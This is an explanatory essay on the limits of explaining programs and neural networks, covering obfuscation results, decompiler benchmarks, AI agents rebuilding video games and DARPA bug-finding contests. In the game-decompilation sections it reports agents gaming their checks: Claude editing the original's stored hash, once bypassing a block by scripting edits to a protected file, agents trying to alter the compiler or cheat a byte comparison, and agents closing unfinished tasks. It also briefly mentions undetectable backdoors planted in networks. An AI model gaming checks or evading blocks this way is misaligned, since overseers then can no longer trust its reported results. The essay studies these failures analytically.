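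If this works more generally, researchers could explain a small model and apply the explanation to a large one. But Sun and Toneva relied on circuits that other researchers had already found to make the language model variants. The method therefore saves less work on a behavior that nobody has studied, and it cannot correct a wrong explanation of the small model.

### Programs that resist explanation

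Cryptography has the clearest examples of programs that nobody can explain efficiently. An obfuscator rewrites a program to hide how it works without changing what it does. Under assumptions that many cryptographers accept, there are obfuscators that guarantee that if two programs of equal length compute the same function, no efficient method can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

It follows that someone could obfuscate either a program that always outputs 0 or one that outputs 1 only on a single secret input, and nobody could efficiently tell which program they had been given. A complete explanation would have to include this, so no efficient method can completely explain every such program. Neural networks can imitate any logic circuit without becoming much larger, so no efficient method can completely explain every network either. In theory, someone could also plant a backdoor (a hidden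 trigger for some chosen behavior) in a network that no efficient test would detect.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) contrasts proving what an obfuscated program does with sampling its outputs. Random trials can estimate how often the program outputs 1 just as well after obfuscation as before. But efficiently proving that it always outputs 1 requires undoing the obfuscation.

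An obfuscated program has an explanation that is easy to check but infeasible to find. Whoever obfuscated the program can reveal the original and the obfuscator's random choices, and anyone can then rerun the obfuscator and compare its output with the obfuscated program. This is an obstacle to explaining a network if somebody has deliberately hidden its workings. It is much weaker evidence about networks produced by ordinary training, which has no known tendency to produce cryptographic obfuscation.

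### Worst cases and typical cases

The hardness results have a similar limitation. An NP-hardness proof typically turns logical formulas into specially constructed networks, and training may never produce anything like them. Choosing the best weights for a network is also NP-hard in general, but training regularly finds good ones. This is only partly reassuring, because researchers can measure a network's error at every step of training but have no equally good measure of how good an explanation is.

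SAT solvers, programs that search for solutions to logical formulas, also do much better than the worst case suggests. They routinely solve industrial formulas with millions of variables, although they fail on some much smaller ones. Since many local circuit queries are NP-complete, researchers can translate them into SAT for these solvers. Hadad and colleagues used a related solver to calculate lower bounds on circuit size in their digit network, and in some runs their circuits matched the bound. A complete explanation has to hold globally, however, and on standard assumptions, finding a globally sufficient circuit can't be efficiently translated into SAT.

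Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but they think the experimental evidence so far suggests otherwise. That evidence comes from the failures of current methods, so better methods could change the conclusion. An explanation also doesn't have to use the smallest circuit, since one with twice as many parts as necessary could still be far easier to reason about than the network.

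### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment theory, has proposed a more general reason for optimism. The argument starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. For example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave 1, and mathematicians can explain roughly why.

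The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a conjecture about reversible logic circuits, in which every output comes from exactly one input. *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* restates a slightly weaker version. The circuit C maps 3n bits to 3n bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

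Suppose n is 10. About a million inputs end in ten zeros, and a random output ends in ten zeros with probability 1/1,024, so we would expect about 1,024 matches, where the input and its output both end in ten zeros. The chance of finding no matches is less than 1 in 10⁴⁴⁰. The conjecture is that there is a fast program for checking a circuit with the help of a hint. Every circuit with no matches has some reasonably short hint that makes the program accept it, but for at least 99% of random circuits, no hint works. The hint acts as a reason for the coincidence, but it need not be a proof, because the program may also accept a few circuits that do have matches.

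Some surprising facts are true by chance. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the center, points out that ten bits can specify about a thousand possibilities. If each had a 1% chance of being true, we should expect about ten to be true by luck. The principle applies only when coincidences are much more common than that.

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, prove that wide networks with random weights give nearly independent outputs exactly when the function applied by each neuron is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. The common function that replaces negative sums with zero must be shifted to bring its average to zero. Such networks show what chance alone would produce, so the paper proposes them as a test case for the conjecture.

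If the conjecture is true and extends to trained networks, their most striking behavior has reasons that a machine can check. Even so, there might be no efficient way to find those reasons, and people might not be able to understand them. Obfuscated programs show that reasons can be much harder to find than to check.

The center has since adopted the more concrete goal, described in *Competing with sampling* (2025), of learning more about a network's outputs than random sampling reveals. *Low probability estimation* describes the center's "matching sampling principle" as the conjecture that if random sampling can estimate some quantity, an algorithm that uses the network's structure can estimate it at least as well. Such an algorithm would be especially valuable for failures too rare for random trials to catch, but it could give accurate estimates without giving people an account of the network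 they could reason with.

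## Laboratory tests of decompilers

Worst-case proofs are a poor guide to how well machines explain the artifacts people actually build. For compiled programs, researchers can measure this by compiling source code they already have, stripping the names from the binary, and comparing a decompiler's output with the original source. The best systems now recover the logic of most short functions but are much less reliable at recovering what the code was for. Output that compiles or reads well may not behave like the original program.

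### A function compiled and decompiled

Suppose a game contains this C function, adapted from an example in GambiConf's *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero*, a newsletter's account of work on a 2001 game:

```c
/* A player can have at most ten lives. */
unsigned add_life(unsigned lives) {
    if (lives > MAX_LIVES - 1)
        lives = MAX_LIVES - 1;
    return lives + 1;
}
```

If MAX_LIVES is 10, the compiler produces roughly these instructions, apart from the ones that enter and leave the function:

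```
cmp r0, #9       compare the number in register r0 with 9
bls skip         if it is lower or the same, jump to "skip"
mov r0, #9       otherwise, put 9 in r0
skip:
add r0, r0, #1   add 1 to r0
```

*CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the series of steps that most decompilers follow to work back from such instructions. A decompiler must first separate code from data, because a binary stores both as numbers. Compilers often place tables of addresses between instructions, and a tool that mistakes a table for code will print meaningless instructions. The decompiler must also find where each function starts. In the 2001 game, one program found 93 functions. The free decompiler Ghidra added about 300, and further searching by an AI agent brought the total to 663. About a fifth of the functions were reachable only through tables of addresses. A misplaced boundary could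 cut our function in two at "skip", leaving a first half that never returns.

The decompiler then translates the instructions into an intermediate language, which is the same for every type of processor and states effects that the instructions leave implicit. For example, `cmp` stores its result in hidden flags, which `bls` reads.

The control-flow graph comes next. Its nodes are blocks of instructions that always run together, and its arrows are the possible jumps between blocks. Our function has three blocks: the comparison, the step that stores 9, and the addition. The comparison can lead to either of the other two, and the step that stores 9 leads to the addition.

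Data-flow analysis follows values through the graph. Register r0 holds several values in turn, so the decompiler gives each its own name:

v₁ = the incoming number  
v₂ = 9  
v₃ = v₁ or v₂, depending on the path  
v₄ = v₃ + 1

From these values it reconstructs variables and types. Since v₁ arrives in the register for a first argument and v₄ leaves in the register for results, the function takes one number and returns one. The instruction `bls` treats numbers as unsigned (never negative), so the decompiler can recover that too. Finally, it recognizes a jump over a single block as an `if` statement (a jump backward would usually mean a loop) and prints C code:

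```c
uint func_1(uint a1) {
    if (9 < a1)
        a1 = 9;
    return a1 + 1;
}
```

This version behaves like the original on every input, but the comment and all the names are gone. We can tell that the result never exceeds ten, but not that it represents a number of lives. A function that raised an alarm level, with a maximum of ten, could compile to the same bytes.

Larger programs lose more information when they are compiled. *REBENCH* (Won, Ma and Jin, 2026) shows a program that reads three numbers into one programmer-defined structure. After the program is compiled without debugging information, the decompiler prints three unrelated variables, `local_1c`, `local_18` and `local_14`. The division into functions can also disappear, because an optimizing compiler may copy a short function into every place that uses it.

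### Guessing what the compiler discarded

Learned decompilers are language models that fill these gaps by guessing. By training on many pairs of source and compiled code, they learn which names, types and structures usually go with which operations. Some translate machine code directly, while others rewrite the output of a conventional decompiler, as *Binary Decompilation LLM with Feedback-Driven Multi-Turn Refinement* (2026) explains. General-purpose chat models can also do this rewriting.

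An example in *Faultless* (Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz, 2026) shows why using a language model to rewrite decompiled code is useful but risky. The original function, `hash_find`, looks up an item in a table. It calls one function to find the item's position and, if there is one, another to fetch the item. A conventional decompiler named these functions `func5`, `func4` and `func1`. GPT-5.5 rewrote the code with the names `hash_table_lookup`, `table` and `key`, which all fit. However, it also replaced the second call with a direct read from an array, so the more readable version was wrong because it left out additional checks that the original call performs.

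Readers can't tell a wrong guess from a right one, while a name like `func1` shows them that something is unknown. Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026), in *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, searched decompiled code for fields, types and function calls that were in neither the model's input nor the original source. Among outputs that compiled, 53% of those with such additions behaved differently from the original, compared with 20% of the rest. Difficult functions may cause both additions and errors, so the additions may not explain the whole difference.

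### Compiling, behaving and reading well

Researchers score decompilers on whether their output recompiles, passes tests and reads like the original. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (2026) counts code as recompilable if a standard compiler accepts it without manual repair. The recompiled code passes tests if it behaves like the original on a chosen set of inputs. It is harder to measure how closely the code reads like the original, so researchers count shared words, calculate readability indexes or ask a language model to judge.

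LLM4Decompile, an early learned decompiler, got 45.4% of functions right on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, but only 18.0% on ExeBench, which uses functions from real projects. *LLM4Decompile* (2024) reported more than twice the accuracy of Ghidra and GPT-4o. Liu, Raff and Micinski later found that plain Ghidra passed 81% of the HumanEval tests, compared with 85% when LLM4Decompile rewrote Ghidra's output, so the reported lead probably depended heavily on the test setup.

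In *DecompileBench*, Gao, Cui and colleagues (2025) used 23,400 functions from 130 real programs. They put each decompiled function back into its program, ran the program on stored inputs, and checked whether every conditional branch went each way as often as before. Liu, Raff and Micinski tested 291 functions from public code libraries. They used fuzzing, which automatically varies inputs to reach as much of the code as possible, and compared return values and changes to memory.

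| Test | System | Recompiles | Behaves like the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Hex-Rays, a commercial decompiler | 58% | 42% |
| | GPT-4o rewriting Hex-Rays | 56% | 35% |
| | MLM, a specialized model | 32% | 20% |
| Liu, Raff and Micinski | Hex-Rays | 81% | 78% |
| | GLM-5.2 rewriting Hex-Rays | 80% | 71% |
| | Ghidra | 75% | 74% |
| | LLM4Decompile rewriting Ghidra | 90% | 62% |

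The two tests use different functions, so their percentages are not comparable. Within each test, though, rewriting the code with a language model made its behavior less accurate. In the last two rows, it also made the code more likely to compile. This can happen when a model replaces a call the compiler would reject with a call to an invented function. Gao and colleagues saw GPT-4o-mini do this with an incomplete call to an error handler. The code then compiled with only a warning, but failed when it ran.

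Language models score higher than conventional decompilers on readability. In the same study, a model acting as judge rated MLM 1,581 and Hex-Rays 1,162. Under the usual formula for these chess-style ratings, MLM would win about nine comparisons in ten, although its code behaved correctly less than half as often as Hex-Rays's. *Decompile-Bench* (2025) reported readability index scores of about 80 for language models and 40 for conventional tools whose output passed tests at comparable rates.

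Conventional tools can also produce readable code that is wrong. Liu, Huang and colleagues describe a function that checks five numbers in order and reports the first that is not positive. The decompiler Angr produced a tidy chain of conditions but treated the numbers as unsigned, so −3, stored in 32 bits, would be read as 4,294,967,293 and pass the check. Ghidra's version was correct, though it contained awkward expressions such as `return (0 < e) + 4`.

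The full benchmark has 240 test functions in eight files, compiled in different ways into 640 programs. A language model had up to 50 attempts to get each decompiled program to compile. With GLM-4.7 making the repairs, 445 of the programs decompiled by IDA, the product that includes Hex-Rays, compiled. Only 15 of those printed exactly what the original printed, and another 117 got part of the output right.

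These figures look worse than the results for single functions. In the IDA programs where function calls could be compared, 83% of the calls matched, but a file contains 30 test functions on average. If each function had an 83% chance of being right, independently of the others, all 30 would be right only about 0.4% of the time. In exhaustive analysis generally, an error rate that is tolerable for one part makes a fully correct account of the whole very unlikely.

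In *SCDBench* (2026), which tested decompilation of smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), models also ranked differently on different scores. GPT-5.3-Codex initially produced code that compiled for 70.2% of 600 contracts, and Claude Opus 4.7 for 56.8%. After a round of repairs, however, Opus 4.7 had the best overall score for preserving what the contracts did.

### Tests that miss errors, and proofs

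One function in ExeBench shows how a fixed set of tests can miss an error. It converts a position number into coordinates in a picture divided into bands six columns wide, with a narrower band at the end. The learned decompiler SK2Decompile used one variable for both the normal width and the width of the last band, but its version passed all ten tests because none of them reach the last band. For position 100 in a picture 16 wide and 8 high, it returned the coordinates (8, −2) instead of (12, 6). Liu, Raff and Micinski generated 100 inputs and found that SK2Decompile's version was right on only 70, while plain Ghidra and Hex-Rays were right on all 100.

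Across three standard benchmarks, 4.9% of the 12,133 outputs that passed every supplied test behaved differently from the original on other inputs. Fuzzing found these differences, but it also misses inputs, so 4.9% is a lower limit. In 25 of 287 functions with known vulnerabilities, LLM4Decompile's rewriting removed the crash that revealed the vulnerability, so anyone who analyzed the rewritten code could conclude that the original was safe.

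Dramko and colleagues replaced tests with proofs. Their program, Faultless, runs two functions on symbols that stand for arbitrary inputs, then tries to prove that they return the same values, make the same calls and change memory in the same way. For loops, it uses induction, trying to prove that if the two functions agree at the start of an iteration, they also agree at the end. It returns a result in under a second for 90% of functions. It has some known gaps, but in a comparison with unit tests it wrongly declared functions equivalent less than 1% of the time.

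Faultless proved 78.6% of GPT-5.5's rewrites of unoptimized functions equivalent to the conventional decompiler's output, and 56.5% equivalent to the original source. The true figures are higher, because Faultless often fails to prove that equivalent functions are equivalent. When tested on pairs of original and decompiled functions that should be equivalent, it proved equivalence for only about half.

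The check also works without the source code, since it can compare a model's version with a conventional decompiler's. Dramko and colleagues therefore used it to give GPT-5.5 feedback on failed attempts, which in one setup raised the share of proven rewrites from 73.5% to 92.1%. Some of the gain came from real corrections, including the missing call in `hash_find`. But Faultless does not measure readability, and GPT-5.5 also changed readable expressions such as `root->left` back into the decompiler's `*(long *)(a1 + 8)`. Some of its final versions were nearly identical to the decompiled code it was supposed to improve.

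### Recovering names

Koller and Schmidt (2026), in *REFORGE*, asked seven language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to name functions from 15 small programs after Ghidra had decompiled them. The models gave exactly the original name 1.9% to 7.1% of the time. An exact match is a harsh standard, because two developers choose the same name for the same function only 6.9% of the time, according to a study that Won and colleagues cite.

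A less strict score counts the words that two names share. The median was zero, so at least half of the suggested names had no word in common with the original. Koller and Schmidt estimate that about one in seven of these were still good names, such as "matrix multiplication" for `mat_multiply`. The rest were no closer to the originals than randomly paired names.

The models largely had trouble naming the same functions. This suggests that the binary often didn't retain enough information to name them. If so, stronger models would help less than we might expect. After decompilation, a typical function's body contained only two meaningful names. A model can look for more evidence in the code that calls the function or in the text the program displays, but it must then analyze more of the program to explain one function.

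### Matching the original bytes

People who rebuild the source code of old video games use the strictest automatic check. In matching decompilation, they write source code that must compile to exactly the same bytes as the original binary. If the bytes match, the program behaves the same on every input, so nobody has to choose tests.

GambiConf's *Can LLMs Really Do Matching Decompilation?* tested matching decompilation on 30 functions each from *Sonic Advance 3* and *Animal Forest*, split equally among easy, medium and hard. The test ran conventional tools first, then gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 up to 12 attempts at each function they failed to match. After each failed attempt, Claude received the compiler's errors or a report of the differences from the target. Over three runs per game, this process matched an average of 74% of the functions. Conventional tools alone matched none in *Sonic Advance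 3* and only a few in *Animal Forest*.

Of the 60 functions, 53 had the same outcome in all three runs. Twelve never matched, partly because of strict time limits and a slow connection to the model. The model's instructions included up to five similar functions that people had already decompiled, along with relevant type definitions. An analyst with an unfamiliar binary would not have this help.

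In the follow-up, GambiConf applied AI agents to the whole 2001 game and had matched 51% of its code by the time of writing. When an agent got stuck, it sometimes tried to alter the compiler to make its code match, but experienced community members rejected these changes. The 60-function test had prevented such changes by letting the model submit only C code.

### Optimized and obfuscated binaries

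Compilers offer several levels of optimization, from O0 (none) to O3 (aggressive). In Gao and colleagues' test, the share of Hex-Rays output that recompiled fell from 71% for O0 code to 51% for O3 code, and the share that behaved correctly fell from 52% to 36%. Liu, Huang and colleagues found O3 code the least readable, but in their benchmark it was the most likely to behave correctly after decompilation and repair. Their test functions are small and were written for the benchmark, so heavy optimization may have simplified them and left fewer chances for decompilation errors.

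Optimization also changes which functions can be tested. In Koller and Schmidt's programs, the number of functions they could evaluate fell from 220 at O0 to 132 at O3 because the compiler merged or removed the others. When they compared only functions that survived at both levels, the naming scores hardly changed. A similar change in which functions were tested may partly explain why the models tested by Won and colleagues did about half as well at naming variables in optimized code for one common processor type.

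Obfuscation deliberately interferes with the decompiler's steps. One common technique, control-flow flattening, cuts a function into blocks and places them in a loop, where a stored number determines which block runs next. Given a flattened `add_life`, a decompiler could correctly print the loop and the stored number, but the reader would still have to work out that they are equivalent to one `if`. Another technique adds conditions that always have the same outcome but are hard to recognize as such, so the decompiler keeps code that can never run. Liu, Huang and colleagues include such conditions among 13 special cases, but the benchmarks described here consist mostly of ordinary compiler output. The benchmark scores therefore probably overstate how well decompilers would handle malware and commercially protected software, whose makers want to prevent analysis.

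### When there is no source to compare

All these benchmarks measure performance against a known answer. An analyst with an unknown binary can still check behavior by running the original and the reconstruction side by side or by comparing their bytes. *Statistical Analysis of Executability and Program Equivalence in Decompilation* (2026) points out that matching test results don't establish that the two programs have the same internal structure. Matching bytes do establish that their machine code is the same. But neither check shows whether `a1` is a number of lives or an alarm level. To learn that, the analyst has to find out what the rest of the program does with the number.

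A trained neural network never had source code, so researchers can't score an explanation of it by comparing the two. They can know the correct explanation in advance only if they build or train a network to carry out an algorithm they already understand, and a method that works on such a network may not work on one that learned its own algorithm.

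## Field reports of AI agents rebuilding whole programs

In 2025 and 2026, hobbyists used AI agents to rebuild the source code of entire video games from their binaries. The agents worked for months, often unattended, on thousands of functions that depended on one another. Benchmarks of single functions don't test this kind of work. In one of the largest projects, the agents spent a month writing code that was readable and ran but was wrong in many places. The developer then gave them an automatic check.

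### A first-person shooter rebuilt in three months

Maurice Heumann (2026) describes the project in *500+ Billion Tokens Later* without naming the game. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens to rebuild* identifies the game as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*, a 2009 shooter. Heumann wanted an accurate version in readable C++, and at first he also wanted bug fixes and support for other operating systems.

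Heumann started with four agents. Three workers decompiled functions using the decompiler IDA, and the fourth agent reviewed their changes. They kept a shared task list, with one entry per source file, and wrote to each other and to the human participants in a chat channel. The workers tended to move on before finishing a function, or to close a task without checking that the work was complete. Heumann dealt with this by sending them an automatic hourly reminder to reread their instructions.

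After a month the agents had decompiled about 80% of the game. It started, showed its main menu and loaded maps, so Heumann believed the code was good. But the agents had given functions the wrong inputs, misjudged how the game laid out its data, invented some logic and removed other logic they considered unnecessary. For example, the original game read certain settings directly from fixed places in memory, and the agents had replaced this with a table lookup that was orders of magnitude slower.

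The reviewing agent caught some bugs but let these errors through. Heumann blames this mainly on himself, because he never defined what counted as correct. Since modernization was one of the goals, a departure from the original could pass for an improvement. The workers also wrote comments justifying their departures, and the reviewer accepted the comments instead of comparing the code with the original. The same thing could happen if one AI model explained a neural network and another judged the explanation after reading the first model's reasons.

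Heumann postponed the modernization and added a check that compared each rebuilt function with the original byte for byte and returned a pass or fail. Compilers discard comments, so the workers' justifications could no longer affect the result. According to Tom's Hardware, the agents first tried to cheat the check. By October 2026, 99% of the game's functions were present and 83% matched the original exactly. Heumann described the game as fully playable. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) reported that he was running 17 agents by then.

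That leaves about 16% of the functions present but unmatched. Some may be equivalent to the originals, because different machine code can do the same thing, while others may contain errors like those of the first month. Being able to play the game doesn't show which are correct, since it was already loading maps when much of its code was wrong.

Heumann estimates that the agents used 600 to 700 billion tokens, at a cost of about €1,200 with subscriptions or at least $200,000 without them. Subscription fees are flat, so they are a poor measure of how much computing the project used. The higher figure is probably a better starting point for estimating the cost of exhaustive analysis by AI.

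### Two Nintendo 64 games

Chris Lewis required an exact match from the start when rebuilding *Snowboard Kids 2*, a Nintendo 64 racing game, in a project that began in September 2024. Lewis's *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games* describes an early stage in which Lewis chose a function, tried to decompile it, and brought in agents only after getting stuck.

In late 2025 Lewis changed both the model and the workflow. A script gave Claude, usually Opus 4.5, the easiest remaining function and moved on to the next when Claude matched it or gave up. The script could run for more than eight hours without supervision. Lewis reported in *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude* that the project advanced more in three weeks than in the previous three months. We can't separate the effects of the two changes, but the model probably mattered, because in one small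 trial Opus 4.5 matched five of seven functions that had been too hard for the weaker Sonnet 4.5.

The matched share of the code rose from about 25% to 58%, then progress slowed because the easy functions had run out. In *The Long Tail of LLM-Assisted Decompilation*, Lewis (2026) describes raising the share to about 75% by starting with functions that resembled ones Claude had already matched. Progress stalled again in early January 2026 with 157 functions left, which were about 5% of the game's functions but contained roughly a quarter of its code. If the unmatched functions in Heumann's game are also longer than average, they make up a larger share of its code than of its functions.

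Claude practically gave up on any function with more than 1,000 instructions. It also had trouble with matrix and vector operations and with graphics code, which the original programmers had written in a shorthand that the compiler expands and rearranges. One function of only 86 instructions remained unsolved for months. Lewis knew it computed an inverse square root, but neither he nor Claude could write C code that compiled to the same bytes.

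Claude also interfered with the check. The project compared the rebuilt game with the original using a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. When Claude couldn't match one function, it changed the stored fingerprint of the original, and Lewis had to discard all the work that followed. Lewis then blocked such changes automatically, but Claude sometimes got around the blocks, once by writing a script to edit a protected file.

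Partial scores caused a different problem. Lewis gave Claude a permuter, a program that makes random small changes to C code and keeps those that raise the percentage of matching instructions. Some changes raised the percentage by deleting a function call that the original contained, and Claude then built on the damaged code. Lewis eventually removed the permuter. Interpretability researchers are at greater risk of this problem because they have to rely on partial scores.

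Lewis thought in February that the Snowboard Kids 2 decompilation might have stalled for good, but it reached 100% in May. Lewis's *Snowboard Kids 2 is 100% Decompiled* reports that a newer model, OpenAI's Codex 5.5, was the most effective on the last ten functions. Volunteers also worked on those functions, and Lewis considers the volunteer community more important to the project than any model.

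Lewis then rebuilt the original *Snowboard Kids* in 84 days, compared with 596 for the sequel. Better models do not account for the whole difference. According to *Decompiling a Nintendo 64 Game in 84 Days* (Lewis, 2026), the game was smaller, with 2,145 functions instead of 2,995, and Lewis now had almost two years of experience, but the game's compiler was harder to work with. Experts had to help with about 4.8% of the changes that produced matches. Lewis also notes that a skilled human team can work at this pace, citing the rebuilding of *Pilotwings 64* in 74 days.

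The agents still did a lot that older tools could not. Lewis had a script run a conventional decompiler on 1,830 unmatched functions, and 17 matched.

### What the agents had to build on

Other games passed major milestones in 2026, including *GoldenEye 007*, *Super Smash Bros. Melee* and *Halo: Combat Evolved*. According to TechSpot, many of the projects that made headlines that year built on five or six years of volunteer work, and AI mostly finished the last part, where such projects used to stall.

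Volunteers also made the automatic check possible. A byte comparison is useful only if the rebuilders have the compiler that the original developers used. The compiler for the first *Snowboard Kids* was a proprietary product for obsolete machines, and volunteers had reverse engineered parts of it and converted it to run on modern ones. More than a hundred pieces of the game came from Nintendo's standard library, and versions of that library were already online. Lewis had to push the agents to start from that code instead of decompiling the same functions again.

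People also had to keep the check reliable. In the rebuilding of *Klonoa: Empire of Dreams*, the 2001 game from the previous section, GambiConf at first accepted the agent's altered compiler, because the game was an early title for its console and might have needed an unknown older version of the compiler. Only the more experienced volunteers realized that this explanation was wrong.

All of this makes it hard to estimate what the agents would achieve on an unfamiliar program without such help. The reports also overrepresent successes, because people are more likely to write about a project that worked than one they abandoned. Heumann estimated his own costs, and none of the projects had a control group, such as a similar team rebuilding the same game without AI. GambiConf ran the 60-function test described earlier partly because Lewis's reports did not compare results on a fixed set of functions.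 That test is better evidence about success rates, but it also relied on volunteers' earlier work.

### The closing of decomp.dev

Many matching projects reported their progress on decomp.dev, a website founded in 2024. On October 15, 2026, its pseudonymous maintainer, Encounter, announced that the site was closing. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, writes that this was because AI had made decompilation trivially easy. Encounter made the more qualified claim that AI can speed the work up considerably if people guide it and review its code.

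Encounter had seen the technology improve. Moyse (2026) reports in *The Community Aspect of Decompilation Has Been Broken* that earlier AI output needed a lot of human repair. Some of it was a cheat, code that compiled to the right bytes but that the original developers could not plausibly have written. Newer models follow complicated instructions better and write more natural code.

Encounter mainly complained about how people used AI. Some copied unfinished projects and had AI "finish" them without contributing to the originals. Others rushed out barely working PC versions of games that volunteers were still decompiling. The site had displayed each project's progress as a percentage to keep volunteers motivated when every fraction of a percent took real effort. Encounter told Koebler that tracking progress had become a "hollow numbers game", played partly by people who just wanted to spend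 tokens and watch the number rise.

Encounter also objected to people calling any PC version a decompilation. According to VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026), the volunteers' main purpose had been to research how the games work. The percentage measured that research reasonably well while people had to study each function to match it, but less well once agents could produce matches that nobody had studied.

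### What a byte-exact match establishes

The decompilation of *Super Mario Galaxy* reached 100% in September 2026. A complete match shows that the rebuilt program is equivalent to the original, but not that anyone understands either one. Gaming Reinvented's *Super Mario Galaxy 100% Decompiled* (2026) nevertheless took the match to mean that people now understood the entire game.

C lets programmers insert machine instructions directly, so somebody could "decompile" a function by pasting in the original instructions, which would produce a perfect match without explaining anything about the function. Volunteers don't accept such matches, but they enforce this rule by judging what a programmer of the time would have written. Even Lewis's finished version of *Snowboard Kids 2* contains a few inserted instructions that force the compiler to produce the right bytes.

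Ordinary matches can also leave the purpose of the code unknown. Lewis's example is a function that takes a number, changes it to four if it is lower, and passes it to a second function. The C code is clear and matches exactly, but it doesn't show why the number must be at least four.

An agent can guess at such purposes, but a byte comparison won't reveal whether a guess is wrong. In the *Klonoa* project, Claude named functions that nobody had decompiled yet and played the game to find out what the stored values meant. When it saw a number fall as the character took damage, it explained that the character drops a collected stone when hit. GambiConf presents this as a mistake that Claude made by assuming *Klonoa* worked like the *Sonic* games. A label based on that assumption would still have passed the byte comparison.

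Lewis does not claim to understand all of *Snowboard Kids 2*. Many of its functions still have automatically generated names, and many of its data structures need work. Lewis thought some of Claude's matches were so awkward that they were hardly more useful for understanding the game than the original machine code.

The match rate can also understate what people know. On the first *Snowboard Kids*, Lewis usually found it harder to get the compiler to produce the right bytes than to work out what a function did. In the sequel, for example, Lewis knew what the inverse square root function computed long before anyone matched it.

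In *Decompiling Fast Food Tycoon 2*, Healey (2026) did not attempt matching. Ghidra decompiled the 4,046 functions of this 2001 business game, and an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol searched the decompiled code while reading the memory of the running game. For instance, it could find where the game stored the player's cash and then look for the functions that changed it. Within days, Healey had learned that the game draws its cities by placing a few hundred small images over a painted background. The analysis was targeted, since the agent examined functions based on what Healey was curious about, and the running game provided a check on the answers.

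Work on a whole program can turn up things that nobody thought to ask about. While exploring *Klonoa*, Claude found a minigame that players open by pressing an unlikely combination of buttons on the screen for deleting saved data. Apparently nobody had noticed it in 25 years. GambiConf suspected that Claude had made the minigame up, but it was real.

The byte comparison has no close counterpart for neural networks. A compiler turns source code into a binary that can be checked against the original, so vague or mistaken code usually fails to match. No equivalent tool turns a description of features and circuits back into a trained network's weights. Until researchers have a comparably strict test, agents that explain networks will work much as Heumann's did in the first month, when the reviewer could judge the work by little except how convincing it looked.

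## Competitions in automatic bug finding, and what experts do

A machine can often check a reported flaw in a program by running the program on the input that supposedly triggers it. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, built two competitions around such checks, one ending in 2016 and the other in 2025. Fully automatic systems found and repaired many flaws in both, but none explained a whole program, and the scoring did not reward doing so.

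### Fuzzing and symbolic execution

Fuzzing, which researchers also used to test decompiled code, means running a program on huge numbers of slightly altered inputs and watching for crashes. A typical fuzzer starts with a few ordinary inputs, changes some of their bytes at random, and records which jumps between blocks of code each run takes. If an altered input causes a jump that no earlier input caused, the fuzzer keeps that input and alters it further. It needs no information about what the program is for.

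Random changes rarely get past a strict check. Suppose a program reads a 32-bit number x and runs a faulty piece of code only if

3x + 7 = 3,000,001

Only one of about 4.3 billion possible values passes. A symbolic execution tool can find it by algebra. The tool treats x as an unknown and collects the conditions x must meet to reach each point in the code. It gives the conditions for reaching the faulty code to a solver, which returns 999,998.

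The weakness of symbolic execution is path explosion. A program with 40 independent two-way branches has 2⁴⁰ paths (about 1.1 × 10¹²). A tool that analyzed a thousand paths per second would need about 35 years to cover them, and ten more branches would raise that to about 36,000 years. Large programs have far more than 50 branches.

Fuzzers avoid the problem by counting jumps instead of paths. Two runs could be enough to take all 40 branches in both directions, after which the fuzzer would find no new jumps. But those runs could miss a flaw that appears only when branch 3 goes one way and branch 29 goes the other.

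Fuzzing and symbolic execution work better together. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017) describes a system in which symbolic execution follows only the paths that the fuzzer has marked as interesting, and looks for inputs that would make the program take an unexplored branch instead. David Brumley's team built Mayhem, which won the 2016 competition. According to *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018), Mayhem found 67% of its bugs by fuzzing and 33% by symbolic execution. In many of the fuzzing cases, however, symbolic execution had first reached a promising part of the code.

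### The Cyber Grand Challenge

Seven systems competed in the final of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge in August 2016. For almost ten hours, they had to find flaws in custom software that nobody had analyzed before, prove the flaws by attacking their opponents' copies, and patch their own (DARPA, *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge*, 2016). The programs were binaries for a specially made operating system with only seven system calls and no file storage. Many members of Team Shellphish, whose system came third, thought this simplicity was the main reason the contest was possible.

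In every round, each system received a score for each program:

availability × security × evaluation

Availability ran from 0 to 100 and measured how well the program still worked after any patch. Security was 2 if no opponent had successfully attacked the program that round, and 1 otherwise. Evaluation rose from 1 to 2 with the share of opponents the system had successfully attacked. A system that neither patched nor attacked a program would get 100 × 2 × 1 = 200 of a possible 400 points, as long as no opponent successfully attacked it. A system that installed a patch lost a full round of points for that program.

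This meant a team could score well by doing very little. The final included 82 sets of programs, and no system broke into more than 15 of them. Team Shellphish calculated that a team that connected and then did nothing would have scored 255,678 points and taken third place, just ahead of Shellphish's own score of 254,452. Mayhem won even though it was offline for most of the second half.

The systems also didn't have to identify the cause of a bug. Team Shellphish's could turn a crash into a working attack without doing so. Mayhem could shift computing power toward programs in which it kept finding bugs, which is a sensible way to find more but leaves the other programs less thoroughly searched.

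In a separate study, Brumley and colleagues ran Mayhem on 37,391 programs, every program available for the Debian version of Linux. They found 13,875 new bugs at a cost of 28 cents each. They tested only part of what each program could do, so we can't tell from the study how many bugs were left.

After its victory, Mayhem played against 14 human teams and came last, though it was ahead of some of them on two of the three days. Brumley says people have better intuition about where to look and invent new kinds of attack, while a machine searches only for the kinds of flaw its programmers specified.

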